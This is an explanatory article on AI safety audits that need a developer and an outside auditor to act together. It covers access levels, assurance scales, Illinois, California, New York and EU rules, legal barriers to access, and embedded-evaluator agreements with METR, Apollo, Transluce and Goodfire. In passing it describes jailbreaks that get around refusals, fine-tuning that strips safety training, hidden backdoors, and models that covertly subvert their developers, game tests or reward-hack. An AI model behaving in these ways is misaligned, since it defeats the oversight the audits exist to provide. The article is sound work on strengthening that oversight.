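# AI safety audits that need the developer and an outside auditor to act together

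## What makes an audit task a joint one

An AI safety audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, to check whether claims about its safety are true. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Outside organisations test the same models, sometimes before release at the company's invitation and sometimes afterwards with no more access than a paying customer has.

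The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, records and staff. An auditor is any outside party that checks the developer's models or safety claims; many sources use "evaluator" or "assessor" instead. Either can finish some checks alone. A joint task is a check that reaches a supported conclusion only if both do their part, because the developer has the model and the auditor has the questions or the expertise.

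### Who holds what

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers guard the weights closely because they are expensive to produce and because people who want to misuse them could get hold of stolen copies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. Developers also have reasons to withhold the model's architecture, the training data (which may contain users' private material, or material that invites a copyright claim), the details of safeguards, and versions of the model without safeguards.

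Auditors also have information to keep secret from the developer. If a test question gets into the training data, a right answer may show only that the model has memorised it. Leaked test methods can also undermine an audit. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and cut emissions only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

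The same paper puts the conflict in set notation. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when one party's private set overlaps with the other's required set, and it is mutual when both P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are non-empty. The second overlap is easy to miss because a developer rarely has a use for the auditor's questions. But the developer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, and watching the auditor work may reveal the questions.

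Auditors contribute different things to an audit. Private and nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research bring test suites and experience in drawing out a model's capabilities. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can also call on officials who know national-security material that no company may see. The developer usually runs the computers used for the test, because auditors mostly reach the model through the developer's API (the interface programs use to send it requests). The developer can then, in principle, record everything the auditors ask. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole process and passes each side only what it should have, but they expect developers to resist giving up control of the testing process.

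In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the typical access of each kind of auditor, from internal teams, who see the most, to users, who see only the system's answers. They conclude that no auditor sees everything. Users still notice failures that never come up in a controlled test.

### Kinds of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted it to AI and added a category in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

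An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. The auditor can prove that the model will write a working phishing email by finding one input that produces it, but cannot establish that no such input exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

White-box access also lets the auditor inspect or run computations on the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while answering) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output). Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or pandering to a user's opinions. An auditor with only outputs can collect examples and look for a pattern, while one with activations can test whether they represent the user as conservative or liberal at all. If they do not, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to the user's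 politics. White-box access still does not show where the training data came from or who approved it.

Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents, logs and staff behind the model. It lets an auditor find out whether the people who rated the model's answers during training were a representative group, but the auditor must also be able to query the model to learn how it answers a new question. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and takes many forms, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

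When Casper and colleagues wrote, publicly known outside audits had relied on black-box access, sometimes with a summary document. They argue that this is not enough, partly because white-box methods are more efficient. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model and then trying the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer who knows the test can train the model to behave on the test cases without fixing the flaw. They acknowledge that some of the white-box methods they favour, especially those for interpreting a model's internals, were still immature.

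Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get. Their main reason is that an output certainly comes from the system under audit, whereas other evidence is less conclusive about what the system does. Black-box tests also remain usable when the developer changes how it trains its models. But Cen and Alur accept that these tests don't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

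*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current scheme. It defines three access levels based on access to the model, information about the model, and time, which earlier writers often did not distinguish.

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information.
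- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information.

Auditors get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. The 20-day minimum comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, auditors have had much less time. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

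An audit task can be joint even if it needs only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues use that term for access to several things an ordinary customer never sees, including checkpoints (saved versions from earlier in training), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and versions of the model that do not refuse requests. The label is fair because the auditor still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but only the developer can supply what the auditor queries.

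### A test for joint tasks

Four steps show whether a check is joint.

1. State the safety claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it.
2. List the inputs that the check needs: the right version of the model, data, questions, skills, time, and freedom from a stake in the result where a stake could distort it.
3. Mark who holds each input.
4. Remove each party in turn, along with everything only that party holds, and ask whether the rest would still support a conclusion.

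Let N be the set of inputs the check needs, D the set the developer has, and A the set the auditor has. The task is joint if neither D nor A contains all of N but their union does. If their union does not contain all of N, cooperation cannot complete the check, and nobody can yet support the claim.

Checks then fall into four groups.

| Who can reach a supported conclusion | Example | Second example |
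|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Searching the training data for the questions of a public benchmark (a standard published test) | Listing every version of a model in use inside the company |
| Auditor alone | Scoring a model on public sale with questions its developer has never seen | Testing a model with published weights against classified knowledge that a government institute holds |
| Either | Running a public benchmark on a released model | Finding one input that gets a released model to break its own rules |
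| Only both | Finding out whether an auditor's secret questions occur in a developer's secret training data | Measuring what a closed model knows about a hazard once its refusals are gone |

The first example in the last row is one of the clearest joint tasks, because one party has the questions, the other has the data, and the comparison needs both. The first example in the "auditor alone" row is less secure than it looks, because each run through the developer's API exposes the questions. For this reason, the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a "semi-private" set for commercial models, and its fully private set is withheld from them.

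### A worked example

An audit might test the claim that a model gives no material help with a listed hazard, such as producing a chemical weapon, even with its refusals removed. Developers train models to decline requests for such help and often add classifiers, separate programs that block certain inputs and outputs. The claim is about what the model can do without these safeguards, which matters because they can fail. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

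The check needs a version of the model without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model, with the classifiers switched off, and only the developer has one. It also needs some assurance that this version is otherwise the same as the one going on sale, which starts with the developer's records. The auditor provides questions about the hazard that were not used in training, and people who can tell a workable answer from one that only sounds right. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what "material" means, for instance by comparison with what a person could do using a search engine and a library.

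Without the developer, the auditor has only the public product, which refuses to answer. The refusal is ambiguous because the model may be withholding the answer or may not know it. The auditor can try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards. If one of them draws out real help, the claim that the model lacks the knowledge is false, but if none does, the auditor has learned very little. The task is therefore joint only when the aim is to support the claim, since an auditor can sometimes refute it alone.

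It is harder to judge whether the developer could do the check without the auditor. The developer has the refusal-free model, can write its own questions and can hire chemists. But it loses questions that the people who train the model have never seen, and a judge with no interest in the release date. It might make up for part of the first loss by keeping a team of question-writers separate from everyone else. If specialists outside government understand the hazard well, strict separation could bring the check close to something the developer can do alone. If the decisive knowledge is classified, separation doesn't help, and the check still needs both parties.

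Keeping the test secret from the developer can make an audit less effective, because the developer often knows best how to bring out what its model can do. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who reviewed an early audit by ARC, the group now called METR, and concluded that they could have made it more successful if they had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues would still rather have the developer share more information about the model than have the auditor reveal the test. They accept that the auditor will rediscover some things the developer already knew.

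Even when both sides do their part, the result is narrower than the claim. It shows only that these experts found no material help within a set number of questions and days. According to Charnock and colleagues, letting the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on data the auditor chooses) gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. They class fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had classed it as white-box.

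### Tasks that only look joint

A check is not joint if the developer and auditor share the work only for convenience. For example, a developer may have spent weeks or months refining its code and settings for fine-tuning a model, and sharing them saves the auditor that time. But an auditor who already has the model and the right to fine-tune it could eventually work them out alone. Similarly, next-word probabilities let an auditor estimate an average score from fewer runs, but an auditor with enough queries can repeat the question until the average settles.

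In other cases the auditor adds only credibility. Suppose a developer runs a sound test, and an auditor repeats it with the same materials and gets the same figure. The repeat is worthwhile because it gives outsiders a better reason to believe the conclusion, but the evidence about the model would have been the same without it. This distinction affects how much responsibility each party bears when a check does not happen.

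It is not always clear whether an auditor's independence affects the substance of a finding or only its credibility. A workable rule is to count independence as an input only where a conflict of interest could change the finding itself, for example through the choice of questions or the decision to stop looking. If independence also counted where it changes only who believes the finding, every audit task could be called joint, and the term would be useless.

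Whether an input is truly necessary is partly an empirical matter. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to play the auditor and varied all three resources together on three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The simulated auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. Queries and computing power mattered more than access.
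- **Manipulation.** It had to spot when a developer reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access was decisive.
- **Lies.** It had to detect lies told by four open language models. One layer of internal activations was the crucial addition, and for kinds of lie absent from its training, still deeper access did not always help.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an "exchange rate" exists between the three resources, so a developer who will not open the model might offer more queries instead. However, most of the models they tested were tiny, and they trained their simulated auditors using full access and known answers, which a real auditor would not have. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical that other resources can replace access. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs even for an auditor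 who has the full training data. The two positions are compatible, since Goyal and colleagues trade access against queries and computing power, while Charnock and colleagues have documents and time in mind. The list in step 2 should name what the check must achieve ("an estimate within two percentage points") before it names a kind of access, because otherwise some tasks will look joint when they are not.

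### How cooperation grows with the level of assurance

An audit includes many checks, and the share that are joint depends on how certain its conclusions are meant to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed scale of certainty. Its lead author works at AVERI, which promotes the auditing of AI companies. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

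The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe only the access an auditor receives.

| Level | Typical length | What the developer provides | What the audit still cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, a switch for safety classifiers, written statements, some interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
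| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
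| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, chips for destructive testing, access for several separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, provided serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

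The chemical-weapon claim shows how the lower levels differ. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor can query several versions of the model with the classifiers off but, according to the scale's description, will miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit. The claim is about those abilities, so an audit can seriously support it only at AAL-2 and above, where the auditor can remove every safeguard and has months to work.

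At higher levels of the AAL scale, the auditor relies less on the developer's honesty and more on its cooperation. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the developer's word. If the claim is that no large training run has gone unreported, the developer signs a statement and the auditor records it, which is hardly a joint task. At AAL-3 the auditor compares computing records against known runs and no longer needs the statement, but it does need the records, the monitoring tools, staff to explain them, and permission to keep looking for years, perhaps from a desk inside the developer's offices.

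Secure test environments can make that cooperation less burdensome for the developer, but the developer must still consent. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that outside evaluations relied on voluntary agreements, and that a developer could decline to take part if it disliked an evaluator's terms.

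## Laws that require, permit or block an auditor's access

Few laws yet require a developer to give an auditor access. Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor and give it access to their records, starting in 2028. The European Union has given its own officials the power to demand access to a model. Other recent laws regulate auditors or require developers to publish information, but do not give auditors a right of access. Separate laws, most of them older than today's AI, restrict what a developer may show to outsiders.

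### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally bill SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists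 in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may attach security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but it may not refuse access on those grounds. The conditions can include a ban on note-taking and copying, or a requirement that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises.

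The Act has no procedure for settling what is "reasonably necessary", and its list of punishable violations doesn't include withholding a document from the auditor. The list does include failing to have the required audit done, so the state's Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit done without the document doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

The auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and public reports. A framework is the developer's written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that its model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess such risks, but the Act does not require any particular outside test.

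An Illinois auditor checking the chemical-weapon claim in the previous section should therefore be able to read the developer's own test results and check whether the developer followed its framework. It is less clear whether the auditor could put secret questions to a version of the model without refusals, because the Act does not define "materials" and a developer could argue that the word covers documents and not a running model. The auditor has a stronger case if the framework promises outside testing, because the developer must comply with its own framework.

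The auditor's report must cover compliance, any material deviations and their explanation, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It need not list information the auditor requested but did not receive. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some of them.

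### California: rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to admit an auditor.

SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of state-recognised auditors called "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them, considering their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending them for reasons such as misrepresentations or cybersecurity lapses. The organisations will report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require them to report their findings about particular developers. Under section 8898.4, no developer has to engage one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's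 author, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons might not count if the developer doesn't need it to comply with any state law.

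Registered auditors may not assess their own work. Anyone who held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Nobody on the team may negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's existing standards.

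California's AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe matters within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available. This is the most useful provision for joint tasks, and Illinois has no equivalent. But the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

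### New York: disclosure without an audit

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The final RAISE Act does not require audits, but accounts differ on when the requirement was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit as part of the Act that Hochul signed, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats its removal as one of the later amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators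 removed it while the bill was still under discussion.

Only a duty to disclose remains. Cooley explains that large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Illinois has the same requirement. A developer that admitted no evaluators can comply by publishing that fact, which may embarrass the company but does not give an auditor access to the model. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, but its authority to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", as quoted by MultiState, is a weak basis for compulsory audits.

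### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In July 2026 DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. It noted that independent audits were under consideration elsewhere and mentioned the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators that has no legal force. Under the Illinois Act, state officials may designate a federal law with equivalent audit requirements, and a developer could then comply with the Illinois Act by complying with that federal law.

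On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, so it gives an auditor no legal right to access a model or document. Its practical value depends on what each company puts in its contract with the auditor.

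### The European Union: access for officials, and a code for everyone else

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives rights of access to the European Commission, not to private auditors. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested from the developer are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

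The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to support a demand for white-box access, although it does not mention weights. The request must give reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the power to fine began on 2 August 2026.

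An outside auditor can use the EU AI Act to gain access to a closed model only by working for the Commission. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, but the developer can do this without an outsider. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

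The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and it goes further for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains two commitments on outside evaluators.

As part of the risk assessment before release, signatories will have both their own teams and qualified independent evaluators test the model. A signatory may skip the independent testing if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if an early search has failed to find a qualified evaluator.

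After releasing a model, signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. An auditor needs this last version to support the chemical-weapon claim. Signatories also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which protects the auditor's contribution to the joint audit.

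The developer still picks the evaluators and publishes the selection criteria. It may provide access through an API, on its premises or on its own hardware, "as appropriate", but the Code does not specify how deep that access must be. Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels in one attempt to make "appropriate" measurable.

### Barriers that are forbidden, conditional or waivable

Developers sometimes explain a refusal by saying that the law ties their hands. Whether it does depends on who can lift the barrier.

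- **Forbidden** access is access that neither the developer nor the auditor can make lawful by its own efforts.
- **Conditional** access is lawful once the parties meet requirements that the law sets.
- **Waivable** barriers are ones the developer can lift by agreeing to.

A developer that withholds access because of a barrier it could waive is making its own decision, even if it has good reasons. The table shows which of the most common barriers a developer can waive.

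| Barrier | Kind | What opens the way |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own trade secrets and confidentiality agreements | Waivable | Developer's consent |
| Secrets belonging to a supplier or partner | Conditional | The owner's consent |
| Customers' personal data | Conditional | A legal basis and suitable safeguards |
| Lawyer-client privilege | Waivable | Developer's consent, at a possible cost in later lawsuits |
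| Inside information about a listed company | Conditional | A duty of confidence and no trading |
| Terms of service and computer-misuse law | Waivable for the developer's own systems | Written permission |
| Export-controlled technology | Conditional | A licence, or staff who do not need one |
| Classified weapons information | Forbidden to people without clearance | A government decision to grant clearance |

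Trade secrets are the most common reason for refusing access and one of the weakest in law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) protects an owner against people who improperly obtain, use or disclose a secret, but it does not stop the owner from showing the secret to someone. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and a confidentiality agreement with the auditor is an ordinary way to do this. Illinois law likewise treats trade secrets as a reason to place controls on the auditor and redact what is published. Access is harder to arrange when the secret belongs to a chip supplier or a company that licensed its data to the developer, because the developer cannot consent on its behalf.

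Rules on personal data protect the developer's customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal basis to share records about identifiable people with an auditor, and must share no more than the purpose requires. Health data and some other categories have stricter rules.

An auditor may want to know how often a released model gave dangerous chemical advice. The developer could run the auditor's search itself and hand over the counts, share a sample of conversations with identifying details removed, or let the auditor read a sample on the developer's own machines under a suitable agreement. Truly anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but conversations are hard to anonymise because people write about themselves. The developer cannot waive these rules, but it decides whether to do the work that makes access lawful.

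Lawyer-client privilege in the United States covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. It belongs to the client, so the developer can give it up. Showing a privileged memo to an outside auditor usually ends the privilege, and someone who later sues the developer may then be able to demand the memo. A separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit can survive that disclosure, as a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a case about a financial auditor. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an incident log does not become privileged just because an engineer sent a copy to the legal department.

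Securities rules matter when the developer or its parent company has publicly traded shares, because a serious safety finding could move the share price. Regulation FD, the US rule against selective disclosure, exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation allows disclosure in the normal exercise of a person's profession or duties. In both systems, the auditor's staff must not trade on what they learn. These rules affect how the parties handle information, but will rarely justify refusing an audit.

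The only clear prohibition in the table covers weapons-related material. US officials may show classified information only to people who have been found eligible by the government, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 adds a special category for nuclear weapon design, and the government has read it as covering ideas that private researchers develop independently. The prohibition can also limit what the auditor contributes, because a government institute cannot show its classified questions to developer staff who lack clearance.

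The US Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An international audit team might therefore need a licence or have to assign part of the work to particular members. Public information is generally exempt.

Many developers' terms of service forbid behaviour that a safety test requires, such as trying to get dangerous answers. Because the developer sets these terms, it can easily suspend them for an auditor. Its permission also largely removes the risk of liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation, although the developer cannot authorise access to somebody else's systems. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully obtain information do not exceed their authorised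 access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A tester who breaks the terms of service is therefore less likely to have committed a federal crime, but the developer can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

### The safe-harbour proposal and what followed

Independent researchers with ordinary accounts usually cannot negotiate permission the way an invited auditor can. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the threat of account suspension or legal action was discouraging useful safety research. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) They asked developers for two voluntary commitments.

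The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, so that the company would not choose its own critics. Developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues saw a risk of favouritism in them.

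US federal law has changed little since. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came largely from the platforms' terms, which an exemption would not change. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the computer-misuse statute, but the policy does not stop companies from suing.

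Signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The promise appears alongside the access commitment for evaluators the developer has selected, so it offers less to the uninvited researchers Longpre and colleagues sought to protect. The Illinois Act and California's two auditing laws contain no comparable protection, so uninvited testers there still depend largely on each developer's policy.

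## Agreeing scope, access and terms before the work starts

Few laws give auditors a right of access, so most auditors have to negotiate it. Their contract with the developer settles which claims they examine, what they may see, whom they may question and what happens when the two sides disagree. A joint task can stop halfway if it turns out to need a record or a person that the contract doesn't cover.

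Several contracts from late 2026 for embedded auditors, whose staff work inside the developer's offices and systems for a period, have public terms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do so. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted a team from METR. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal computations.

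### Claims, models and periods

The parties should first agree on the claim the audit will test. OpenAI has described its earlier external testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods and arriving at a claim about some capability. This suits a search for unknown problems, but the two sides may later disagree about whether it covered a particular claim.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, separates assessments of a model's capabilities from assessments of the safeguards that limit the harm it can do. The chemical-weapon claim from the first section is about capabilities, so the auditor needs a version of the model without refusals. If the developer had claimed instead that its safeguards stop dangerous answers, the auditor would need the product as customers use it. A contract that mentions only "testing for chemical risk" doesn't specify which version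 the auditor will test.

Apollo's agreement is the most explicit about claims. It concerns subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not draw out subversion.
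3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo can examine training incentives through the training data and the rewards the model received. To check internal use, it needs logs of what the models did and a complete list of the models in use. The detectability claim depends partly on whether the raw chain of thought reveals what a model is planning.

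The claim about internal use is probably the hardest to support, because a single unexamined model or month could contain an exception. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. Apollo could therefore support the claim only for those models and periods, although OpenAI's claim refers to "models" in general.

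METR's agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try. It can follow up surprises only if they occur in that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

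In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Apollo has four months for its work, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Six weeks is about 30 working days before subtracting the Christmas and New Year holidays, so the margin over the 20-day minimum in the EU code may be small.

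### Records, tools and conversations

A developer can grant an auditor access in general terms or item by item. Anthropic granted METR access in general terms. According to *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. An auditor with such access can follow a lead from a test result to the code behind it without negotiating each step.

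Anthropic can ask METR to redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from what it publishes. The Reuters report does not describe these as limits on what METR may see. The difference matters because an auditor can still base its conclusions on evidence it has seen but may not publish.

METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the other two. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

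OpenAI's agreements grant access item by item. Transluce may use a handful of models, at least one of which is internal to OpenAI, and read their raw chains of thought. It may also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and run some of its own tests. This is considerably more access than auditors had before. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received API access to the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire.

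Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues had not found any outside evaluator piloting this kind of white-box access on a closed model. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, so the work may do more to improve the models than to inform outsiders about them.

The contract also needs to state the grounds for withholding a record. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find it hard to tell whether a security reason is genuine without seeing the material. A written refusal that names the ground and describes the withheld record would at least let Apollo work out which of its four claims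 the refusal affects.

Interviews can fill gaps in documents. An engineer may know that a monitoring system was off for a week, or that the auditor is searching the wrong place for useful logs. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as people intend). OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, although Apollo may suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee outside the approved group contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

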